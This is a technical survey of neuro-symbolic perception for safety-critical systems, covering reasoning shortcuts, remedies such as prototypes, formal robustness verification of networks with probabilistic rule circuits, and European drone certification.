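In the last two rows the ambulance drives at a pedestrian, although the emergency rule is sensible and the program applies it correctly. A perfect record on the ordinary rule would not reveal this problem, but the explanations would. Each time the car stopped for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty street with a green light, the trace would have listed a red light as the reason.

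### Counting the shortcuts

Let $g$ be the true values of the symbols in a scene, $\alpha(g)$ the values the network outputs, and $\beta$ the rules, which turn symbol values into an answer. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if $\alpha(g) \neq g$ for at least one combination of values, and yet

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

This version covers networks that output definite values. A network can also split probability between values, for instance by giving `red_light` and `pedestrian` half each. In DeepProbLog and similar systems, these split shortcuts are mixtures of definite solutions, so counting the definite ones is enough.

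The two symbols in the stop rule have four combinations of values. Only one means "go", so the network has to get that one right. The other three all mean "stop", so the network can output any of the three for each of them and still fit the labels. That gives 3³ = 27 possible mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. With 15 of the shortcuts, the ambulance would drive on in at least one emergency with a pedestrian ahead.

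In general, $M$ combinations with the same answer multiply the count by $M^M$. If the network also has a `green_light` symbol that the stop rule doesn't use, two combinations mean "go" and six mean "stop", so there are 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624 ways to fit the labels.

### When they disappear

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the network's design. If the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly has learned the intended symbols. This theorem assumes that each image determines its symbols and that the symbols determine the answer. It also assumes that the program becomes less certain of its answer when the network spreads probability over combinations with different answers, which is true of DeepProbLog.

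For an unrestricted network trained only on answers, the count is zero only if every combination has a different answer. A stop-or-go label has only two values, so it can't do this for four combinations, and the engineer has to add something. The stop rule is small enough to work out what each addition does, assuming all four combinations occur in training.

| Addition to training | Shortcuts left | Dangerous in an emergency |
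|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 | 15 |
| Reconstructing the image from the symbols | 5 | 4 |
| Emergency driving as a second task | 3 | 0 |
| Labels for pedestrians in every scene | 3 | 0 |
| Labels for both symbols in every scene | 0 | 0 |
| Separate detectors, each seeing only its own kind of object | 0 | 0 |

Reconstruction requires a second network to redraw the image from the symbols, so the first network can't give two different combinations the same symbols. It doesn't prevent the first network from swapping the names of pedestrians and red lights. Emergency driving works as well as pedestrian labels because, in an emergency, the ambulance stops exactly when there is a pedestrian. In the three shortcuts that remain, the network misjudges the traffic light only when a pedestrian is present.

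Separate detectors remove every shortcut here because a detector that receives only images of traffic lights can't respond to pedestrians. But other software has to cut up the image first, and the training data have to be varied enough. If pedestrians appear in the data only at red lights, the car will still stop correctly there even if the pedestrian detector never turns on.

For larger programs, a tool called countrss estimates the number of shortcuts before training, assuming that the network processes separate objects separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as a constraint problem and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. The stop rule has such a symmetry because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves it unchanged.

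### Why the drone systems are mostly spared

People labelled the drone systems' symbols directly. For ProMis, they labelled changes between satellite pictures, and for NeuroSymLand, they labelled the class of each pixel. When NeuroSymLand's network classified a roof as flat ground, it made an ordinary recognition error, which tests on labelled pictures can reveal.

If someone fine-tuned the network through the landing rules, using only "safe" and "unsafe" as labels, the network could confuse people with trees. A nearby person and a nearby tree both make a site hazardous, so the confusion wouldn't increase training error. The drone would still avoid both, but if an operator later relaxed the rule about trees, it could land near a person it had classified as a tree.

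### Label accuracy and concept accuracy on real driving images

Researchers in this field call the symbols "concepts" and the final answers "labels", and measure the accuracy of each separately. Their main real-world test is BDD-OIA, a set of about 22,500 frames from car cameras. Each frame has annotations for four possible actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) and for 21 concepts that may explain them, such as a red light or a person in the way.

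In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) trained DeepProbLog on the actions and tested several ways of using concept labels for just 126 frames. Besides accuracy, they report the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. They also report collapse, the share of possible concept values that the network never outputs. All the versions below have a separate network branch for each concept.

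| Training | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Pretraining on the 126 frames | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Concept labels for the 126 frames during training | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Prototypes from the 126 frames | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

When trained only on actions, the network chose the right action about three times in four but almost entirely failed at identifying the reasons. The separate branches didn't prevent this, because each branch received features of the whole frame and could respond to any object in it.

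Concept accuracy is misleading here. On average, each concept is present in about 12 percent of the training frames, so a network that always predicted "absent" would be about 88 percent accurate, higher than any row in the table, but its F1 score would be 0. The concept for a person in the way, probably the most important for safety, is present in only 116 of 16,080 training frames.

Prototypes gave the best concept F1, at 0.16, but this is still very poor, and label accuracy fell by 14 points. Andolfi and Giunchiglia describe the score as more than twice that of the best baseline, though their fuller results include a baseline at 0.11. The reported standard deviations are about as large as the scores.

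The labels in BDD-OIA are also a problem, because they mark a pedestrian as present only if the pedestrian is the reason the car stopped. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show a frame in which people are crossing in front of the car at a red light, but the pedestrian label is absent because the light already explains the stop. A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would output a red light and no pedestrian, and the ambulance would drive on. So even when people label the symbols directly, an engineer has to check that the labellers gave each symbol the meaning the rules need.

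*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses a simpler version with six concepts and one stop-or-go label. The written stop rule agreed with 97.1 percent of the released stop labels before any training, but a single label barely constrained the six concepts. The problem also affects large pretrained models. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports a vision-language model's concept accuracy on SDD-OIA, a simulated counterpart of the driving task. Accuracy was 0 percent before fine-tuning on concept labels and 37 percent afterwards, and it reached 32 percent in scenes that differed from the training data.

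### Prototypes and other remedies

A prototype is an average of labelled examples. The network turns each image into a point $z$ in an abstract space, and the prototype $m_c$ of a concept value $c$ is the average of the points for a few images labelled with $c$. The probability of $c$ for a new image depends on how close its point is to each prototype:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{-\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2}}{\sum_{c'} e^{-\lVert z - m_{c'} \rVert^2}}$$

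If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "red light" and 3 to the one for "no red light", the probability of a red light is 0.88. Training through the rules still moves the points, but the labelled examples keep each prototype tied to its intended meaning. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled example per concept value can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every occurrence. The proof assumes that images with each meaning form a separate cluster in the abstract space. This is plausible for handwritten digits but much less so for pedestrians, who may be near, far, or half hidden by a van.

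They compared prototypes with other remedies on a version of the digit-addition task designed to encourage shortcuts. Training covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, which leaves 49 shortcuts. "Semantic loss" in the table is an alternative to DeepProbLog that uses the rules only as a penalty during training.

| Remedy | Extra cost | Label accuracy, DeepProbLog | Concept F1, DeepProbLog | Concept F1, semantic loss |
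|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Reconstruction | A second network | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Entropy term, which rewards using all the digits | Very little | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| All three above | All of the above | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| Prototypes | One labelled image per digit | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

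With the entropy term, DeepProbLog got 99 percent of the sums right while misreading nearly every digit. Prototypes were the only remedy in the table that worked with both systems, and they needed ten labelled images. But some of the benefit comes from the labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia used altered copies of the same ten images to pretrain and supervise an ordinary DeepProbLog network, its concept F1 rose to 0.81. In a task about shapes and colours, pretraining alone did almost as well as prototypes. In that task, leaving one concept value without any labelled image lowered the F1 of DeepProbLog with prototypes from 0.94 to 0.65.

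Training on several tasks requires a set of labels for each task, and whether it removes the shortcuts depends on the tasks chosen. In a small digit example by Marconato and colleagues, learning both the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading, but learning the sum and which digit is larger still leaves a shortcut. Their overview lists ten remedies. Researchers had tested four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, and none had removed all the shortcuts.

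If shortcuts remain, the robot can at least be less confident about the affected symbols. The BEARS method trains an ensemble of networks, usually five to ten, and rewards them for finding different readings that all fit the labels. Suppose one network classifies a lone pedestrian as a red light and another classifies the pedestrian correctly. Averaging their outputs gives each symbol a probability of 0.5, so an ambulance that has to be nearly certain the road is clear would wait. The program should apply the rules to each network's output before averaging. Both outputs imply "stop", so the ordinary rule then gives "stop" a probability of 1. Averaging first and treating the two symbols as independent would give 0.75.

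BEARS needs no concept labels, but it multiplies the computation needed for training and does not remove the shortcuts. If all the networks learn the same shortcut, they agree, and their average is confidently wrong. BEARS may be most useful for deciding what to label. Marconato and colleagues report that asking people to label the concepts the ensemble is most uncertain about reduces the number of labels needed.

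### Learning safety predicates for robot arms

*Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUPRO, a system from TU Darmstadt and other institutions. NEUPRO deliberately trains its network through safety rules written by experts, such as one against holding scissors close to a person. Labelling every relation between every pair of objects would take a lot of work, so NEUPRO can learn from images labelled only with the rules they satisfy or violate, or with labels for some of the predicates.

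An existing object detector, Grounding DINO, first finds the objects named in the rules. A small trainable network then gives each predicate, such as `close(scissors, person)`, a soft truth value between 0 and 1. NEUPRO computes "not" as $1 - x$, "and" as a product, and "or" as a smooth version of the maximum:

$$\text{or}(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \gamma \log \sum_{i} e^{x_i/\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The result is not the probability that at least one condition holds. The warehouse robot had two reasons to stop, each with probability 0.2, and the probability of at least one was 0.36. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this formula gives 0.207. Many moderate hazards therefore count for little more than one, and an engineer can't interpret a value of 0.2 as a 20 percent risk. As printed, the formula can also slightly exceed 1. In return, NEUPRO avoids the expensive compilation that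 exact probabilities require.

Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on REASON, a new set of pictures of real robots, with seven tasks about hazards such as collisions and sharp objects pointed at people. NEUPRO judged 92 to 100 percent of scenes correctly in the individual tasks, and 92 percent when one model handled all seven. A conventional classifier trained separately for each task scored between 79 and 98 percent. The vision-language model Qwen3.5 scored 55 percent on the combined tasks, whether or not its prompt included the rules.

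The design should make shortcuts less likely than in the driving example. The object detector already separates scissors from people, and several rules share the same predicates, which works like training on several tasks. Ye and colleagues also tested the predicates directly and reused them with new objects and in new tasks, where a shortcut would show up. The predicates stayed accurate, but the direct test used only five images per predicate.

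Despite the paper's title, these experiments classify still images and don't control a robot. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that NEUPRO has no information about an object the detector misses, and that it can't yet express rules about how a scene changes over time.

### Rules about sequences of events

Some safety rules concern the order of events, such as "after an alarm, the valve must never open". Lorello, Carnevali and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning from Temporal Sequences in Safety-Critical Systems*, tested whether a system can judge such rules from raw signals. They generated 1,000 sequences of 10 to 25 steps, with three pictures of sounds at each step standing in for sensor readings. The rules followed three patterns common in safety engineering:

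- Immediate failure: once one event has happened, another must never happen.
- Liveness: one event must always be followed by another.
- Real-time response: within a certain period, one event must be answered by another before the period ends.

The system classified the pictures, checked relations between them, tracked the state of the rule and then decided whether the sequence was valid. The hybrid version used DeepProbLog for the relations and an automaton, a step-by-step tracker derived from the rule, for the state. The neural version had to learn both. Lorello and colleagues gave both versions the correct answers for all four stages during training, so a wrongly learned symbol would show up even when the final answer was right.

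| Accuracy | Immediate failure | Liveness | Real-time response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, pictures | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hybrid, relations | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Hybrid, state of the rule | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Hybrid, final decision | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Neural, final decision | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Guessing, final decision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two versions recognised the pictures about equally accurately on the immediate-failure pattern, and the hybrid version did better at every later stage. But on the hardest pattern, the hybrid version's final decisions were close to chance. Lorello and colleagues attribute this to severe overfitting in the stage that tracks the rule's state, even though the relations generalised well to new sequences.

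Small errors also build up over a sequence, as they do along a drone's route. If a system is 87 percent accurate on one relation and its errors are independent, it gets through 25 steps without a mistake only 3 percent of the time. Not every mistake changes the final decision, but under a rule such as immediate failure, one false detection can cause a valid sequence to be rejected.

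## Verifying networks and rules together against small image changes

Labelled test images can reveal a wrongly learned symbol only in those images. A robot's camera will never record exactly the same pixels again, and a change too faint for people to notice can make a network misread an image. Formal verification tries to prove that a network behaves correctly on every image within a set distance of a test image. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas et al., 2025) extended this from single networks to systems in which networks supply probabilities to a compiled rule circuit.

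Take a test image $x$ and a small number $\epsilon$, and consider every image $x'$ in which each pixel differs from $x$ by at most $\epsilon$. A classifier is robust at $x$ if it gives all these images the same correct label. For a program that outputs the probability that its rules hold, Manginas and colleagues call the system robust at $x$ if

$$\min_{x' :\, \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} P(\text{rules hold} \mid x') > 0.5$$

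Earlier methods could verify networks against logical rules, but not probabilistic reasoning. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) made it possible to check requirements such as "stop in front of a stop sign" by using networks inside the specification.

A compiled circuit contains only additions, subtractions and multiplications, which network verifiers already support. Manginas and colleagues therefore attach the circuit to the networks' outputs like extra layers and export everything as one graph in ONNX, a standard file format for networks. An existing verifier, auto_LiRPA, then bounds the final probability directly.

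### Two networks and one traffic rule

Their example has two rules. If there is a red light or a car in front, the vehicle must brake. It must also either brake or accelerate, and never both. One network detects red lights and cars in a dashcam image, and another chooses the action from the same image. The compiled circuit computes

$$P = (1 - c)(1 - r)\,a + b$$

where $c$, $r$, $a$ and $b$ are the probabilities of a car in front, a red light, accelerating and braking. With $c$ = 0.8, $r$ = 0.6, $a$ = 0.3 and $b$ = 0.7, the result is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724. Braking always satisfies the rules, and accelerating satisfies them only if there is neither a car nor a red light.

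The paper also gives the general formula for weighted model counting, which treats all four symbols as independent facts. Applying that formula as written to the same numbers gives about 0.497, so the image would fail the 0.5 test. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Brake | Accelerate | Probability if independent | Probability if one choice | When the rules hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
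| yes | no | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 | always |
| no | yes | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.3 | no car and no red light (0.08) |
| yes | yes | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0 | never |
| no | no | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0 | never |

Treating the actions as independent assigns a probability of 0.42 to taking both or neither, but the action network can only select one. Its outputs always add up to 1, so 0.724 is the right answer for this system. In ProbLog, the programmer would avoid this mistake by writing the actions as mutually exclusive alternatives, as in the shielding program.

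The threshold of 0.5 makes sense if the vehicle always takes the more probable action. A braking probability above 0.5 then satisfies the test whatever the detector's output. If the vehicle instead sampled its action from the network's probabilities, a score of 0.724 would mean a 28 percent chance of breaking the rules, even if the detector's probabilities were correct.

### Passing ranges through the system

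Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Every pixel starts with the range from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. For a weighted sum, the lowest result comes from the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. For example, if $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2a - 3b + 0.5$ lies between 0.4 and 1.4. The verifier repeats this kind of calculation through every layer and then through the circuit.

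Suppose the networks' outputs have these ranges for all the images under consideration:

| Output | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Car in front | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Red light | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Accelerate | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The probability of no car is then between 0.2 and 0.3, and the probability of no red light is between 0.6 and 0.7, so their product is between 0.12 and 0.21. Multiplying by the range for accelerating gives 0.012 to 0.084, and adding the range for braking gives a final range of 0.612 to 0.984. The lower end is above 0.5, which proves that the system is robust at this image.

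The true range is narrower. The lower end, 0.612, combines a braking probability of 0.6 with an accelerating probability of 0.1, but these two must add up to 1. Enforcing this gives

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.12 = 0.648 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.21 = 0.921$$

as the lowest and highest values. The looser range is still safe to use because it contains the true one, but it can prevent a proof. If the braking probability could fall to 0.45, and the accelerating probability could therefore rise to 0.55, simple intervals would give a lower limit of 0.462 and the verifier would fail to certify the image. The true minimum would be 0.516, which passes.

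Here an engineer can remove the looseness at no cost by writing the circuit differently:

$$P = 1 - (1 - b)\,\big(1 - (1-c)(1-r)\big)$$

This version replaces $a$ with $1 - b$ and uses each remaining probability only once. Simple interval arithmetic then gives the exact range, 0.648 to 0.921.

A circuit that uses the same probability more than once has a similar problem. For the warehouse robot, the probability of stopping is $p + (1-p) \times 0.2$, where $p$ is the probability of a person. If $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.3, the true range is 0.28 to 0.44, but simple interval arithmetic gives 0.24 to 0.48 because it combines a low $p$ in one place with a high $p$ in the other.

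### Why exact bounds are hard to compute

If all but one of the input probabilities are fixed, the circuit's output is a linear function of the remaining one, so its highest and lowest values lie at the ends of that input's range. Applying this to each input in turn shows that the overall extremes occur when every input is at one end of its range. With $n$ inputs that can vary separately, there are $2^n$ combinations of endpoints to consider.

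An exact method that starts from the written rules has to search these combinations and do weighted model counting for each one. Manginas and colleagues conclude that the problem is $\text{NP}^{\#\text{P}}$-hard. $\text{NP}^{\#\text{P}}$ is the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution efficiently if it had a procedure for counting the solutions of logical formulas. Their published conference version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025), states more precisely that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete. PP is the class of problems that ask whether more than half of the possibilities satisfy a condition.

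Both kinds of difficulty arise in the special case where some facts can have any probability from 0 to 1 and the others have a probability of exactly one half. The query's probability can exceed one half exactly when there is a way to set each fact in the first group to true or false that makes the query true for more than half of the possible outcomes of the second group. Deciding whether such a setting exists is a standard $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-complete problem.

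Knowledge compilation removes the repeated counting, but the number of combinations remains, and finding the best one is still NP-hard in general.

Many short safety rules avoid this search. If a program contains no "not" and its facts are independent, raising the probability of any fact cannot lower the probability of the query. Two circuit evaluations, one with every input at its lower bound and one with every input at its upper bound, therefore give the exact minimum and maximum. The braking rule is almost as easy, since a higher braking probability always raises the query's probability and a higher probability of a car or a red light never does. The search becomes difficult when the effect of one fact depends on the others. In a sum of digits, for example, making a 3 more likely can raise or lower the probability that the total is 10, depending on the other digits.

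### Scaling up with handwritten digits

Sums of digits are therefore a demanding test, and Manginas and colleagues used them to measure how the computation required grows with the size of the circuit. They trained a small network, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers, to 98 percent accuracy on single digits. They then grouped the 10,000 test images into sums of two to six digits, using each image once.

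They compared their method with a hybrid that also uses interval bounds for the network but uses the optimisation program Gurobi to compute exact bounds through the circuit. The table gives the results for $\epsilon$ = 0.001. The ranges are averages for the probability of the correct sum.

| Digits | Range, hybrid | Range, intervals throughout | Sums verified, hybrid | Sums verified, intervals throughout |
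|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.871–0.981 | 0.871–0.982 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 0.815–0.972 | 0.815–0.974 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 0.764–0.962 | 0.763–0.965 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 0.731–0.928 | 0.716–0.958 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

Using intervals throughout verified almost as many sums when there were fewer than five digits, but about 33 fewer of the 2,000 five-digit sums. Most of the decline from one row to the next occurs because longer sums contain more images that can fail. If each digit passed independently with probability 0.952, the hybrid would verify 90.6 percent of two-digit sums and 78.2 percent of five-digit sums, which almost exactly matches the observed results.

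The difference in running time was much larger. Manginas and colleagues say their method scales exponentially better than the hybrid. It finished every test on a single processor thread, while Gurobi could use up to 1,024. Within 72 hours, the hybrid verified no five-digit or six-digit sums at $\epsilon$ = 0.01 and finished less than 5 percent of the six-digit sums at $\epsilon$ = 0.001. Manginas and colleagues also tried Marabou, an exact verifier, but it could not handle some operations in the combined graph. It took an average of 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone.

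### Dashcam images

For the driving test, Manginas and colleagues used ROAD-R, a set of 22 dashcam videos with labels for road users, their actions and their locations. They sampled a frame every two seconds and kept 3,143 that fitted the rules. In each, the vehicle was either moving with no red light or stopped car in front, or standing still with a red light, a stopped car in front, or both. This left out harder moments, such as rolling towards a red light or stopping for a pedestrian.

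Each network had four convolutional and two fully connected layers and took as input a 240 × 320 pixel image with three colour channels, or 230,400 numbers. Manginas and colleagues trained the networks on 80 percent of the frames and tested them on the rest, where the detector was 97.2 percent accurate and the action network 96.3 percent. If they assigned frames at random, pictures from the same traffic stop could appear in both sets, which would inflate the accuracies.

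The table shows the share of test frames for which the verifier proved that the rules hold with probability above 0.5. The second column gives $\epsilon$ in brightness steps of an 8-bit image, assuming pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| $\epsilon$ | Brightness steps | Frames verified | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% | 0.091 s |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% | 0.092 s |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% | 0.091 s |
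| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% | 0.092 s |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.00% | 0.092 s |

Even the largest $\epsilon$ is only about a quarter of one brightness step on the 8-bit scale. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one whole step in some pixel, so none of the certificates would cover any other image that the camera could save at this size. Resizing a larger picture can produce fractional steps, but ordinary camera noise would still exceed $\epsilon$.

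The shares that Manginas and colleagues call "robustness" are lower limits on actual robustness. A frame can fail verification because some nearby image breaks the rules or because the intervals are too loose, and the driving results don't separate the two. Searching for counterexamples near the unverified frames could narrow the uncertainty. The circuit is small and adds little looseness, since exact bounds through it gave nearly the same results. The intervals loosen mainly in the networks, which add together the possible changes in many pixels.

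The time of 0.09 seconds per frame is more encouraging. Each certificate applies only to images very close to one test frame, so a vehicle would need to compute a new one for every frame. On comparable hardware, it could do this about ten times a second.

### Tighter bounds and trustworthy tools

More precise verifiers already exist. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN, which builds on auto_LiRPA, won that year's competition. α,β-CROWN bounds outputs with linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the connections between outputs that plain intervals lose. If the bounds are still too loose, it splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately.

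Splitting also helps in the braking example. Dividing the braking range at 0.75 creates two cases. In the first, the braking probability is 0.6 to 0.75 and the accelerating probability is 0.25 to 0.4. In the second, they are 0.75 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.25. Applying simple intervals to each case and combining the results gives 0.63 to 0.9525, which removes half the excess width at each end of the range obtained without splitting. Further splits would remove more, but each one adds computation.

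Training can also make a network easier to verify, for instance by including the interval bounds in the training objective. Manginas and colleagues expect this to let them certify substantially larger image changes. Current benchmarks are still limited. The competition's vision transformers had two or three layers and classified only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and their robustness test changed each pixel by at most one brightness step.

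The proof must also describe the software that actually runs. *TorchLean* (2026), which implements networks and bound checking in the proof assistant Lean, points out that a certificate for the wrong exported graph is still valid, but for a different computation. If an export error swapped the braking and accelerating outputs before they reached the circuit, the verifier would certify a vehicle that accelerates at red lights. *TorchLean* uses the same graph for execution and verification to prevent such mismatches.

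Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while computers store numbers with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues describe how the result for an image very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. To allow for this, an engineer could require a lower bound somewhat above 0.5 for a safety rule.

### Limiting how far recognition errors spread

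A bound on the networks' outputs already limits how much the program's answer can change. Chen and Zhao (2025, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*) study networks that recognise attributes, such as a sign's colour and shape, and pass them to a probabilistic circuit that identifies the object. They prove that an attack can change the final probabilities by no more than the sum of the changes it causes in the individual attribute predictions. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent given the image.

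The argument also applies to written rules. In the braking example, the probabilities of a car and a red light can each change by 0.1 and that of braking by 0.3, so the final answer can change by at most 0.5. The actual range is only 0.273 wide. Adding the individual changes needs no circuit evaluation, but the resulting bound grows with the number of symbols, so it soon becomes useless as programs get larger.

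Chen and Zhao also changed how the system combines its outputs, so that a few wrong attributes need not change the answer. In their example, a no-entry sign is red and round and has a slash. If an attack makes the network report blue, the system can still count that result towards the no-entry sign because no other sign matches it as closely. As with an error-correcting code, if every pair of classes differs in at least $d$ attributes, the method can tolerate $\lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$ errors.

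The braking rule has no such redundancy, because "car in front" and "nothing in front" differ in a single symbol. This means $d$ = 1, so the method tolerates no errors. An engineer could add more symbols, such as wheels, brake lights and a number plate, but glare might hide all of them at once.

### What a certificate leaves out

Suppose there is a stationary car ahead and the detector reliably misses it, giving a probability of 0.02 for a car and 0.02 for a red light. The action network also misses it and accelerates with probability 0.98. The circuit gives

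$$0.98 \times 0.98 \times 0.98 + 0.02 \approx 0.961$$

and if these outputs hardly change for nearby images, the verifier certifies the frame. The property compares the chosen action with the detector's report, and here both are wrong in the same way. In this case robustness makes matters worse, because the vehicle keeps missing the car however slightly the image changes. An engineer should therefore also require the detector's output to match the label, and count only frames that meet both conditions.

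An attacker can exploit the same gap by tampering with the training data so that a particular mark in the image triggers a wrong output. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) found that a symbolic layer can reject wrong outputs that contradict its rules, but wrong outputs that satisfy the rules remain a danger. For example, if a mark made the detector report an empty road and the action network accelerate, the symbolic layer would accept both outputs.

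Unfamiliar objects are a related problem. The braking program has no symbol for a fallen tree, so accelerating towards one doesn't break any rule. The certificate would be correct even though the specification omits this hazard. According to Marra and colleagues, a guarantee covers the user's intentions only if the formal specification captures them and the symbols keep their meaning.

The proof does not cover fog either, but here the reason is the size of the change. A light haze that mixes 10 percent white into a picture raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.19. This change of 0.09 is 900 times the $\epsilon$ of 0.0001 at which Manginas and colleagues verified 83 percent of the frames. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.09 would be impractical because the proof would then have to cover every pattern of changes up to that size, and almost none of them look like fog.

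### Proofs about blur, brightness and fog

A better approach describes the disturbance with a few numbers and verifies the system for every value of those numbers. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) worked with the company Elbit Systems to do this for a wildfire detector designed for aircraft. The network has 92,481 parameters and compares two small infrared images, one from before any fire and one that may show a fire.

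Refaeli and colleagues first checked that making a fire brighter never lowers the network's score. They put an extra layer in front of the network that computes

$$\text{image} = \text{background} + s \times \text{fire pattern}$$

so the only input is the brightness $s$, which they varied from 1 to 2. α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases within five minutes each. It proved the property for 56 percent and found a counterexample for the other 44 percent. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean a missed fire, because the score can drop a little and still be high enough to raise the alarm. But a detector that is less confident about a brighter fire in nearly half the cases deserves investigation, and Refaeli and colleagues use the counterexamples to guide retraining.

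They also tested whether the detector still raises the alarm under any blur that the sensor could plausibly produce. The test varied four numbers: two for the fire's position within a pixel, one for the amount of blur and one for brightness. The verifier proved the property in 548 cases, found counterexamples in 212 and reached the four-hour time limit in 1,251. (Their description mentions 1,698 cases, but these results add up to 2,011.) Going from one number to four made most cases too hard to finish within the limit. The verifier also couldn't handle the manufacturer's blur formula, so a second network approximated it. The proofs apply to this approximation, whose errors on test data were smaller than the sensor's noise.

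This method should combine well with written rules. An engineer could put a haze layer in front of both driving networks, with the circuit behind them, and verify the braking rule for every amount of haze up to 10 percent. That would cover uniform haze, but real fog obscures distant objects more, so a faithful model would also need the distance to everything in the picture.

Moving the camera shifts pixels in ways that a limit on each pixel's change can't describe, so these changes need separate treatment. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) develops proofs for changes in which a flat surface appears from a new angle. Snow has no convenient formula, so *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses generative models, trained to produce realistic variations of images, as part of the specification. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification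 of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly uses a learned, compact description of driving images, including ones with altered brightness and motion blur, and verifies a vehicle's controller over regions of that description. Such proofs cover only images that the generative model can produce, so they exclude wet snow stuck to the lens if the model never learned to generate it.

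Verification can use measured perception errors instead of a model of the image disturbance. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound how wrong perception is likely to be, then verifies the rest of the control system for every error within those bounds. The bounds vary with the system's state, so they can be tight where a vehicle's perception is accurate and wider elsewhere. The method can account for a detector that often misses cars if the recorded data contain those misses. Its guarantee is statistical and weakens if conditions change, whereas a proof about pixel changes holds for every image it covers.

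## What certification requires and what written rules contribute

An aviation authority has to judge a whole operation, including the aircraft, the crew, the route and the people below, while a proof about small image changes covers only part of one component. No authority appears to have approved a drone that combines neural perception with probabilistic logic, so the best guide to what approval would require is the ordinary process for drones, which is well documented in Europe.

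### How Europe approves drone flights

Regulation (EU) 2019/947 divides drone flights into three categories. The open category covers low-risk flights, such as flying a light drone within sight and away from crowds, and requires no authorisation. The certified category covers the riskiest flights, such as carrying passengers, and has an approval process much like that for manned aircraft. Deliveries beyond the pilot's sight usually fall into the specific category, between these two, where the operator assesses the risk and applies to a national authority for permission.

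The usual method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in September 2025, and the full text is in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The target for ground risk is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people not involved in the operation, a rate comparable to that of manned aviation.

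SORA has ten steps. The operator describes the operation, then rates the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the number of people living below. A second rating covers the chance of meeting manned aircraft. Measures that reduce either risk can lower its rating. Together the ratings give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL. The SAIL determines who checks the drone's design and how much evidence the operator needs for 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, human error and operating conditions.

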